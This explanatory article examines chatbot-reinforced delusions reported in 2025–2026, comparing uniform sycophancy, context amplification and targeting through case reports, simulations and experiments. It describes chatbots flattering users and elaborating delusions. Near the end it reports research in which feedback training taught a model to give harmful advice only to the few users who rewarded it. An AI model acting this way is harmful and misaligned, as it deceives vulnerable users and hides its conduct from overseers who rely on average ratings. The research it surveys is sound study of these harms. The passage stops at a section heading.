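# Chatbot-reinforced delusions: selective misleading or uniform sycophancy?

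## What was reported in 2025, and what is in dispute?

Chatbot-reinforced delusions are false beliefs that form or grow stronger during long conversations with an AI chatbot. The chatbot agrees with the belief and adds detail to it, and the user becomes more certain, sometimes over weeks or months. Journalists and clinicians began to report many such cases in the spring and summer of 2025. Most involved OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others involved Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok. Some users lost their marriages or savings, and some were admitted to psychiatric wards or died.

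Published transcripts leave little doubt that the chatbots gave these people false and flattering answers. It is much less clear why these people in particular were harmed. OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from spring 2025, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and the great majority of them never reported anything similar. Perhaps the chatbot flattered everyone alike and only some users were susceptible, meaning more likely than others to be drawn into a false belief by the same replies. Or perhaps it misled certain users more because something in their messages marked them as susceptible.

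### The reported cases

Some users believed they had made a great scientific discovery. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, thought he had discovered a new mathematics that could break encryption. Tom Millar, a 53-year-old former prison officer in Sudbury, Canada, asked ChatGPT about the speed of light in April 2025, and within weeks he had sent dozens of papers to academic journals. He also used ChatGPT to write an application to succeed Pope Francis, which gave The Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026) its title.

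Other users came to believe in a conspiracy or a false reality. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who concluded that he was trapped in a false universe. Audience Intelligence's summary of a BBC investigation describes a Grok user who waited with a switchblade for a van full of people because a chatbot persona named Annie had told him they were coming to kill him.

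Spiritual missions and soulmates are common in these reports. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two whose conversations with ChatGPT moved from marriage advice to interdimensional "Guardians". Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, summarise the log of a user who tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet. Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach at sunset in April 2025 for a date with a fellow writer named Aven, who never arrived, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

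Some users decided the chatbot itself was alive. A man in upstate New York who goes by James spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from its makers, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT worker and novelist, asked ChatGPT to play the main character of his latest thriller. The character took the name Eva and wrote of feeling a spark of consciousness. Biesma gave up his freelance work and hired two developers to build an app that would share Eva with the public.

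These types can overlap within a single conversation. Brooks also came to think that he had found a message from aliens and that his mathematics had made ChatGPT sentient, and Millar felt that God was inspiring his physics. In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) sort the reported beliefs into four similar themes, using cases that other researchers had compiled from newspapers and magazines. They also note that the person often starts with practical questions, moves on to personal ones, and only then drifts into delusion. Brooks used to ask about weight loss and about his dog, which had eaten a shepherd's pie. Millar first used a chatbot for letters about a compensation claim. So most of these people started out using a general-purpose product for everyday tasks, not looking for a mystical companion.

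Case counts vary by source. The Human Line Project, an online support group, keeps its own tally, which a 2025 press figure repeated by Chandra and colleagues put at almost 300 cases. The latest published figure is 414, which Audience Intelligence credits to the BBC investigation. The group's membership is counted separately and includes relatives and friends of the people affected. The Straits Times reported 300 members in 2026, and Michigan Public reported around 200.

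Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, started the collection after a relative who was convinced that ChatGPT was sentient spent three weeks in hospital against their will. He searched Reddit for people describing something similar and privately asked them to tell their stories through a Google form. In the first week he sent about 25 messages and received around ten responses, six of which involved a death or a hospital stay. These people had already posted about their experiences and were willing to answer a stranger, so the proportion can't be used to estimate the rate among users in general.

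OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people a week if it has 800 million users. Nobody outside the company has been able to check the figure, and it would include people who were already ill before they used ChatGPT. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin point out in *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) that no one knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively without coming to harm.

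For the question of who gets misled, this gap matters more than the uncertain total. A collection of harmed users' cases includes what ChatGPT wrote to Millar about the speed of light, but not what it wrote to everyone else who asked about it that month.

### How a chatbot arrives at its replies

Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. To produce a reply, the model uses the conversation so far to calculate a probability for every word fragment that could come next. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. When the user answers, the model processes the conversation again, including the chatbot's earlier replies.

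The model therefore need not have any settled opinion on a user's physics. If it called a theory brilliant on Monday, that sentence is part of the text from which it generates Tuesday's reply, and a reply in the same tone is more likely than one that breaks it. The company's training and instructions initially make the chatbot act as a polite, helpful assistant, but Augustin and colleagues draw on earlier work that treats this as a role, which a user can lead the chatbot to abandon, on purpose or without noticing. They also cite a small experiment in which an irrelevant detail influenced what the model wrote next. Researchers gave GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it completed the sentence with "school bus driver".

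Prediction alone doesn't produce a pleasant assistant, so companies train the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Staff first tune the model on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. User-feedback training, the part based on what users like, adjusts the model to produce more of the replies they rate highly, for example with a thumbs-up.

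A user may give an answer a thumbs-up because it was right or because it was nice to read, and training adjusts the model the same way in both cases. People tend to rate agreement well, so over many rounds the model drifts towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like".

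On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company tentatively concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. No test before launch had measured sycophancy. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of ordinary users who tried it liked it.

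The Straits Times notes that Millar's and Biesma's troubles, like many others, escalated after this update. The dates allow only a loose connection. The update was live for only days, while Biesma's attachment to Eva ran through the first half of the year, and Brooks asked his question about pi in May, after the update was gone. Whatever drew these people in must also have been present in the ordinary versions of the model. At least one of them also played an active part. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August, Millar, by then deep in his cosmology, found a way to switch back to the older model.

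ChatGPT had also gained cross-chat memory that same month, a feature that carries information from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. Before then, a new conversation began almost blank, with at most a list of "saved memories", facts the user had asked the chatbot to keep. From 10 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the chatbot also drew on "chat history", whatever it had gathered from all past conversations. Willison (2025), a software developer who followed the change on his weblog, reports that paying customers got the feature first and free users began to get it on 3 June.

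When memory is on, earlier conversations can affect a chatbot's answers in a new one. A theory the user developed over three weeks can influence the answer to a question that never mentions it, and so can anything the user has said about sleep, medication or a failing marriage. OpenAI says that memory has made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. The new memory and the flattering update came about two weeks apart, so a rise in cases after April 2025 could be due to either, or to more press attention.

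### Delusions and "AI psychosis"

The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychosis is a broader syndrome that usually involves delusions and may also involve hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and a loss of the ability to manage daily life.

Newspapers settled on "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Many clinicians and researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions", the term recommended in a 2026 *Lancet Psychiatry* study, partly because it fits the symptoms better. Nearly all the reports are about beliefs, and few describe hallucinations, which are typical of schizophrenia. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this, although they favour a stronger name. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions" because it names a symptom and leaves open which illness,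 if any, the person has.

The other reason to prefer "associated" is that it means only that the delusion and the chatbot use occurred together, without implying a cause. Augustin and colleagues define AI-associated delusions as persistent false beliefs that user and chatbot develop together through sustained interaction. They state plainly that no reported case has established that the chatbot caused the delusion. It may have triggered the delusion, amplified it, or only supplied the theme for an illness that would have developed anyway. Tong and colleagues argue for "AI-induced psychosis" because it names the technological trigger, but then explain that they do not mean "induced" causally. "Associated" seems the better term because it doesn't need that disclaimer.

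Even "delusion" may be too strong a word for some of the cases. James recognised his own story a few paragraphs into a newspaper article about Brooks and began to let go of his belief, so it was hardly fixed in the manual's sense. Augustin and colleagues say that some reported cases may be delusion-like beliefs below the diagnostic threshold, and that what happens to previously healthy people may be closer to being drawn into a conspiracy theory or cult than to schizophrenia. The phrase "delusional spiral" refers to a long conversation in which user and chatbot build up a false belief and the user grows more confident in it. It avoids the diagnostic problem because it describes the conversation rather than a patient.

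Delusions about machines are old. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper on patients who felt that an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires. Later delusions involved radio, television and satellites, which, unlike chatbots, could not reply to the patient. Tom Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London and a co-author of both the *Lancet Psychiatry* study and the review by Augustin and colleagues, says in an article carried by the Pulitzer Center that delusions are now, probably for the first time, "happening with the machines". If he is right, the chatbot's replies are part of how these delusions develop, so it matters what determines those replies.

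### Three explanations

*Uniform sycophancy* is the explanation that the chatbot validates all users alike, and that harm differs because users, or their luck, differ. Millar says that when he asked ChatGPT about the speed of light, it replied that nobody had ever thought of things this way. If uniform sycophancy is correct, a great many people got similar replies to ordinary questions, and most of them took it for politeness. Chandra and colleagues formalize the idea in a mathematical model of a conversation. Whenever their simulated chatbot is being sycophantic, it picks the response that most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced. It isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular, so if the user ends up certain of a falsehood, that certainty has emerged from the exchange.

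A uniformly sycophantic chatbot applies the same rule to every user, though the amount of praise can vary. Augustin and colleagues mention research suggesting that sycophantic replies become stronger when users state a belief with more certainty and in the first person. A user who states a false belief confidently may therefore get more agreement than one who states it hesitantly, even if the chatbot has no information about either user beyond how they phrased the claim.

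*Context amplification* is the explanation that the chatbot continues whatever the conversation already contains, so unusual ideas get unusual replies without the chatbot using any cues about the user's susceptibility. Biesma's Eva is a simple example. He had asked for a character in a thriller, and such a character might well declare that it was becoming conscious. Augustin and colleagues distinguish sycophancy, which is approval without challenge, from two other tendencies of language models: mirroring the user's vocabulary and sentence structure, and extending the user's own ideas and history with new content made to fit.

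They illustrate the difference with a man who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt. The chatbot answered "Great eye" and agreed that the receipt needed a full analysis, which is plain sycophancy. It then claimed to find references in the receipt to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. To produce these, it had to do more than agree. It drew on the man's earlier conversations and continued in the same spirit. The authors present their account of how these habits combine as a hypothesis, which the receipt example doesn't test.

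*Targeting* is the explanation that the chatbot misleads more about the same claim when the conversation contains cues that the user is susceptible. Misleading here means producing statements that leave the user with a false belief, whether or not there is anything like intent behind them. Suppose two men ask, in identical words, whether the number plates on their street contain a message for them. One has said nothing about himself, while the other has mentioned that he lives alone and hasn't slept for four nights. The chatbot is targeting if it confirms the message more often for the second man. Confirming it equally often for both could still mislead them, but it wouldn't be targeting.

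The definition is based on behaviour, so a model can meet it without a plan, a motive or an awareness of the user as a person. Augustin and colleagues likewise say that their descriptions of chatbots refer to patterns in generated text and imply no intention. Training could in principle produce this behaviour without anyone at the company wanting it or knowing about it. It could also produce the opposite, making replies more careful when a user shows signs of distress. OpenAI has tried to train for that, and told reporters that with GPT-5 the rate of replies falling short of its "desired behaviour" on mental health dropped by 65 to 80 per cent.

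The explanations come apart in what they lead one to expect.

| | Ordinary users with ordinary topics | The same claim from users who seem more or less vulnerable | A different model given the same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sycophancy | They get the same flattery and validation, mostly without harm | Equally misleading replies to both; only the effect on the user differs | Depends on how sycophantic the second model is; a franker one pushes back even late in the conversation |
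| Context amplification | They get ordinary replies, because there is nothing strange to continue | Equally misleading replies, as long as the ideas and style of the earlier conversation are the same | Tends to carry on in the same vein, because the push comes from the transcript |
| Targeting | They get comparatively accurate replies, even when they try out an odd idea | More misleading replies to the user who seems vulnerable | Depends on whether the second model reacts to the same cues; with the cues deleted, a model that does react misleads less |

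The middle column is the most useful because it is the only one where targeting predicts something that neither rival explanation does. Finding that ordinary users get flattered too would support uniform sycophancy, but it would not rule out some extra misleading of vulnerable users. The last column helps separate the model's contribution from the conversation's, provided the second model gets the whole transcript. Someone who takes a theory to a rival chatbot for a second opinion, as Brooks did with Gemini, changes both the model and the conversation history, so a sober answer could be due to either.

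A single model with one default personality can still respond differently to different users, because its answers depend on its input, which includes whatever users have revealed about themselves. The fact that everyone talks to the same model therefore doesn't make uniform sycophancy more likely than selective misleading.

Context amplification and targeting are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because a cue about the user is also a piece of context. A man who hasn't slept for four nights may write more, jump between subjects and find significance everywhere, and a chatbot that mirrors its user will do the same. The replies he gets would then be stranger than a rested user's, even if the chatbot made no use of his vulnerability as such. Real conversations are nearly always flawed as evidence in this way, because the people who seem most vulnerable also make the strangest claims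 in the most excited prose.

The remedy is a matched comparison, in which two users or prompts differ only in the feature being tested. The tester keeps the claim and its wording the same, adds or removes the sentence about sleep, and compares the replies over many runs. If the sentence makes the replies more misleading, that counts as targeting, even though the model is still predicting the next fragment of text.

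A single chatbot might flatter everyone a little, invent details freely once the subject turns to secret codes, and mislead a user who sounds lonely even more. The dispute is then about how much each habit contributes, which affects the remedy. A general reduction in sycophancy would deal with the flattery. Reducing the invention might take shorter conversations, or a memory that doesn't carry a theory from one chat to the next. Extra misleading of lonely users would be the easiest to miss, because OpenAI's trial of the April update relied on aggregate ratings from a small sample of users, and a fault that affected only a few susceptible people would hardly change such an average.

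## Can a chatbot that follows one rule for everyone mislead only some users?

The usual explanation for how ChatGPT could flatter everyone alike but harm only some users is that those users were more susceptible. But in the mathematical model that Chandra and colleagues published in February 2026, a flattering chatbot leaves some users certain of a falsehood and others certain of the truth, even when all users are identical.

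### One round of the simulated conversation

The simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulated world, they are safe. She talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she thinks it 70 per cent likely that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70 per cent chance of saying so.
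2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Chandra and colleagues compare these to the day's headlines, such as a new study on autism or a report of a child's reaction to a flu shot.
3. The chatbot picks a reply. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two facts, chosen at random.
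4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she treats every reply as an honest report.

π therefore measures how often the chatbot is sycophantic, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models, but use it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

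Each fact is weak evidence, with a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. An alarming report therefore has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the user's odds on danger by the ratio of these, 1.5. A reassuring report divides the odds by 1.5. Reports of opposite kinds cancel out, so the total change in the odds depends only on how many more reports there are of one kind than of the other.

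| Surplus of alarming replies | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | User's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user at any point becomes at least 99 per cent confident of the falsehood (odds of 99 to 1). A user who starts at even odds reaches that threshold with a surplus of twelve alarming replies.

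### Identical users, different outcomes

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), spirals were very rare because they required an unlucky run of unrepresentative facts, which the settings imply happens to fewer than 1 user in 100. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and kept rising with π, until half of all users spiralled at π = 1. The other half became just as certain of the truth, but for no better reason, because a chatbot that is always sycophantic ignores the facts.

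The user's own statements determine which belief the chatbot reinforces. If she happens to voice her fear of vaccines in the first round, the chatbot supports it, her belief in the danger rises to 60 per cent, and she becomes more likely to voice the fear again. If she had happened to say that vaccines were probably safe, the same chatbot would have pushed her towards believing that. In the model at π = 1, a user who voices the false opinion first has about a 74 per cent chance of ending up certain of it. Once she has received three more alarming replies than reassuring ones, she is only 77 per cent confident, but her chance of reaching certainty is already 97 per cent.

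Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up claims at random rather than to suit the user. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above 0. Falsehoods that follow the user's opinion accumulate, while random ones tend to cancel each other out.

All the users in this experiment start with the same belief, trust the chatbot equally and reason in the same way, so only chance determines who spirals. Uneven harm is therefore not evidence that the chatbot targeted anyone, or that the people harmed were unusually susceptible.

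The users who spiral receive more false claims than the users who learn the truth, although the chatbot applies the same rule to both. Someone comparing the two sets of transcripts could easily conclude that the chatbot had singled out the first group. A matched comparison would avoid that mistake.

### Truthful chatbots and wary users

Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that could report only true facts but still chose the one that suited the user best. Users spiralled less often than with a chatbot that could make things up, but the rate was still significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1.

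This happens because the chatbot chooses between two facts. Each has a 2/5 chance of being alarming, so the chance that at least one is alarming is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent. A truthful but always sycophantic chatbot can therefore support a worried user in 64 per cent of rounds, compared with 40 per cent for an impartial one. When the user is undecided, the facts still tend to move her towards the truth. Once she is more than about 71 per cent confident of the falsehood, she asks for support so often that the true facts she hears make her more confident of it on average.

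The other remedy was to warn the user. This "informed" user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how much. She tries to work out both π and the truth about vaccines from its replies. She spiralled much less often. Her rate of spiralling was significantly above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. It declined from 0.6 upwards because near-constant agreement is easy to detect, and a user who detects it tends to disregard the replies and stay undecided.

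Oddly, combining the remedies by pairing an informed user with a truthful sycophant caused more spirals than pairing her with a lying one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that she finds a biased selection of true facts harder to notice than invented facts because it leaves fewer statistical traces.

The risk to the informed user is still small in absolute terms, because Bayesian updating limits it. If she starts from even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave, she can reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The trusting user does so half the time at π = 1. Most of the damage in the simulation therefore comes from the trusting user's mistaken belief that the chatbot is impartial.

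This qualifies the claim in the paper's title that spirals happen "even in ideal Bayesians". The users who fare worst reason perfectly, but from a false premise. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* also overstates the result, since the published rates come from simulations, not a proof.

Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase in risk is dangerous at scale, and quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people. Real users may also heed a warning less than the simulated user does. Transcripts show that both Torres and Brooks came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. In other studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even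 welcomed it.

### Users who start from different places

Real users start with different beliefs, and in the model a moderate difference in starting belief leads to a large difference in outcome, even when the chatbot follows the same rule with everyone. If the chatbot is always sycophantic and free to invent claims, a user who starts out 50 per cent confident of the falsehood has a 50 per cent chance of becoming certain of it. That chance falls to about 3 per cent for a user who starts at 23 per cent, and rises to about 97 per cent for one who starts at 77 per cent.

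The model assumes that users start out undecided, which fits some delusions poorly. Few people start out 50 per cent confident that a restaurant receipt contains a demonic sigil. Someone who thought it very unlikely would usually say so, and a sycophantic chatbot would agree with them. The assumption better suits questions on which people are undecided, such as whether their idea about physics is any good. The model can explain the stranger beliefs only if the user already leans towards them or the chatbot introduces them.

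*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) builds differences between users into its equations. The variable *H* is the logarithm of the odds on the delusional view, so zero means the user is undecided and a positive number means they lean towards delusion. The user's scepticism pulls *H* back, while the conversation pushes it further in whichever direction it already leans, with a force of *a* × *H*. The strength *a* is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user's view and the user's "love for flattery", or how far a pleasing answer affects their judgement.

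For a user with no natural lean, the equations have a sharp threshold at *a* = 2*r*, where *r* is the rate at which she would drift from either view to the other without a chatbot. She returns to being undecided if *a* is below the threshold, but if *a* is above it, any small lean grows until her belief settles on one side. With *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 1. If a chatbot echoes every user with strength 0.8, a user whose love of flattery is 1 has *a* = 0.8 and stays undecided, while one whose love of flattery is 1.5 has *a* = 1.2 and settles on one side.

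Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting convictions "unshakeable", which holds only well beyond the threshold. The equations give a settled belief of about 74 per cent at a total of 1.2, and the total must reach 2 for belief to reach 90 per cent. In the model, strong outside evidence can also reverse a settled belief. The model is theoretical, and Ghosh and colleagues do not estimate either number from real users.

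A product of 1.2 could come from a chatbot with an echo of 0.8 and a user who loves flattery, or from a chatbot with an echo of 1.2 and an ordinary user. The second case would be targeting if the chatbot gave the stronger echo only to people who seemed vulnerable. The belief would settle at the same level in both cases, so that level alone would not show whether the chatbot was targeting anyone.

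### Why harmed users' transcripts cannot settle the question

A chatbot that treats all its users alike can still mislead some far more often than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people use such a chatbot. One per cent of them, or 10,000 people, are susceptible and have a 5 per cent risk of becoming deluded. The other 990,000 have a risk of 0.01 per cent. We would then expect 500 cases among the susceptible users and 99 among the rest, so about 83 per cent of the cases would come from 1 per cent of the users.

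A journalist who collected all 599 transcripts would find that the chatbot had misled every one of these people and that most of them were vulnerable. The transcripts alone would not show whether the chatbot had picked them out, though the journalist might naturally suspect it. A second set of invented numbers shows how a chatbot that did pick people out could produce exactly the same 599 cases.

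| | Uniform sycophancy | Targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable-seeming users who get a long run of misleading replies | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Other users who get one | 99,000 of 990,000 (10%) | 990 of 990,000 (0.1%) |
| Share of these misled users who become deluded | 50% of the vulnerable, 0.1% of the others | 10% of both groups |
| Cases | 500 and 99 | 500 and 99 |
| Misled users who come to no harm | 99,401 | 5,391 |

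In the first column, uniform sycophancy, users react differently to the same replies, while in the second, targeting, they get different replies. Context amplification could also produce the second column's numbers if the vulnerable-seeming users brought stranger ideas to the conversation. Under uniform sycophancy, the chatbot badly misleads 98,901 ordinary users without lasting effect, compared with only 891 under targeting. A collection of harmed users' transcripts, however large, leaves these people out because they never became cases.

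The amount of use also matters. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, an article on mechanisms and clinical risks, it is plausible that existing psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which makes their condition worse. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, nobody can reach 99 per cent confidence in fewer than twelve rounds, so the danger is to a person who stays up all night talking about vaccines, not to one who asks a single question and leaves. If vulnerable people have longer conversations, they will make up a large share of the cases even if the chatbot treats them exactly like everyone else and they are no easier to persuade in each round.

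### Feedback through the conversation

The simulated chatbot applies the same rule in every round and, unlike a real chatbot, does not consider its own earlier replies. Earlier rounds affect it only through the opinion the user states next. The model also leaves out users' attachment to the chatbot, although Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that people in these episodes often spend excessive time with it and withdraw from others.

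*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that includes both. Its first version appeared in July 2025, seven months before the simulation. The title borrows an old psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the paper's account, a user voices a belief and the chatbot validates it fluently and confidently. This strengthens the user's belief, partly because people give more weight to information that fits what they already think. The user then expresses the stronger belief, and the chatbot adapts its replies to it. A parallel process strengthens the user's sense of a personal relationship with the chatbot, which can make its answers harder to doubt and other people easier to avoid.

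The loop combines sycophancy with context amplification, and it doesn't require the chatbot to target anyone. Dohnány and colleagues still expect it to affect some people more than others, because people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence and isolated people may talk to chatbots for longer. Dohnány and colleagues also speculate that the disorganised language typical of psychosis and mania might push a chatbot into unusual replies, because it is unlike most of the text used in training. That would be context amplification triggered by the user's writing style.

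To test whether such a loop could occur, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played a worker who suspected, with varying degrees of paranoia, that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six styles, ranging from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, more paranoid chatbot messages predicted more paranoid messages from the worker in the next turn (coefficient 0.374), and more paranoid messages from the worker also predicted more paranoid chatbot messages (0.450).

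This evidence is modest, because a language model imitating a paranoid person may not change its mind the way a person would, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce the paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and call many aspects of their proposal speculative. The evidence on attachment is also weak. Heavy users of ChatGPT are more likely to regard it as a friend and tend to have worse psychological and social outcomes, but that doesn't show which came first. In one study that Dohnány and colleagues cite, how much people's beliefs shifted on general-knowledge questions depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was.

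Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. All 19 had experienced delusional episodes that seemed linked to a chatbot, and most were members of the Human Line Project's support group. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. They estimated separately how much users and chatbots influenced each other and how much each influenced its own later messages.

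| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half of it has faded | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | ×1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | ×1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | ×1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | ×3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's reply, but the effect disappeared almost immediately. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest effect overall, because the chatbot kept producing delusional replies once it had started. In about a quarter of its messages, this influence alone raised the odds of another delusional reply more than sevenfold. A model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data significantly worse.

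If these estimates are right, Chandra and colleagues' simulation lacks the strongest part of the process. Their chatbot changes sides as soon as the user does, whereas the chatbots in the logs tended to continue in the direction they had already taken. They might therefore not validate a user's moment of doubt. This behavior is closer to context amplification than to sycophancy in the strict sense.

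The statistics can't fully establish this. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject for an hour will contain many delusional chatbot messages in a row, whether or not each one caused the next. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows dependence over time, not definite causation. Their classifier also made errors, and about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not delusional according to most human raters. All 19 people had come to harm, so the study has the same gap as the worked example. It can show how a spiral keeps going, but not how often the same replies leave other people unaffected.

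Other people are missing from these models too. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) extends Chandra and colleagues' simulation by adding someone the user talks to after the chatbot, and argues that a sycophantic conversation harms that person as well.

### Experiments with people

Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to induce delusions to study them. But researchers can test a milder version of the same mechanism. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapted a classic puzzle in which people try to find a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. The 557 participants first saw 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. A person who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel confirmed, although the guess is wrong.

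Their mathematical analysis compares an unbiased source, which picks its examples from everything that fits the true rule, with a sycophantic one, which picks examples that fit the user's guess. If the user mistakes the sycophantic source for the unbiased one, each example makes them more confident in their guess without giving them any new information about the rule. Averaged over many users, the mix of right and wrong guesses stays the same, but each user becomes surer of their own. Here, too, a source that follows one rule for everyone strengthens true beliefs in some users and false beliefs in others, depending on what they believed at the start.

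Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned each participant in the experiment to one of five versions of the chatbot. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and received new examples from GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
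| Chose examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chose examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth version was told to praise participants enthusiastically, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule. The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Like the truthful sycophant in the simulation, it gave true examples, meaning ones that fitted the real rule, but it misled people through its selection of them.

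Batista and Griffiths assigned people at random, so differences between people who seek out a chatbot and people who don't can't explain the result. Uneven dropout may have affected it a little, since 16.1 per cent of the people shown random numbers gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The larger uncertainty is whether the result carries over to beliefs that matter to people. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and confidence rose by only about five points with the ordinary chatbot. Batista and Griffiths also cite earlier work by Rathje and colleagues, in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent.

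These experiments support a part of the uniform sycophancy explanation that the simulations had to assume, that a chatbot's ordinary habits can make ordinary people surer of a mistake. Batista and Griffiths did not vary what the chatbot knew about its users, so their results don't show whether it would have chosen its examples differently for someone who had mentioned four nights without sleep.

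## Can training on user approval teach a model to single out susceptible users?

A chatbot can learn to pick out the users who will reward it for bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* in November 2024, months before the first wave of reports about ChatGPT. They trained a language model on approval ratings from simulated users. When only 2 per cent of those users approved of harmful advice, the model learned to give them harmful advice and to behave properly with nearly everyone else.

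The targeting explanation comes from this experiment, which shows that training on user feedback can produce targeting without anyone intending it. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened in ChatGPT, and OpenAI has published only part of what an outsider would need to find out.

### How the training worked

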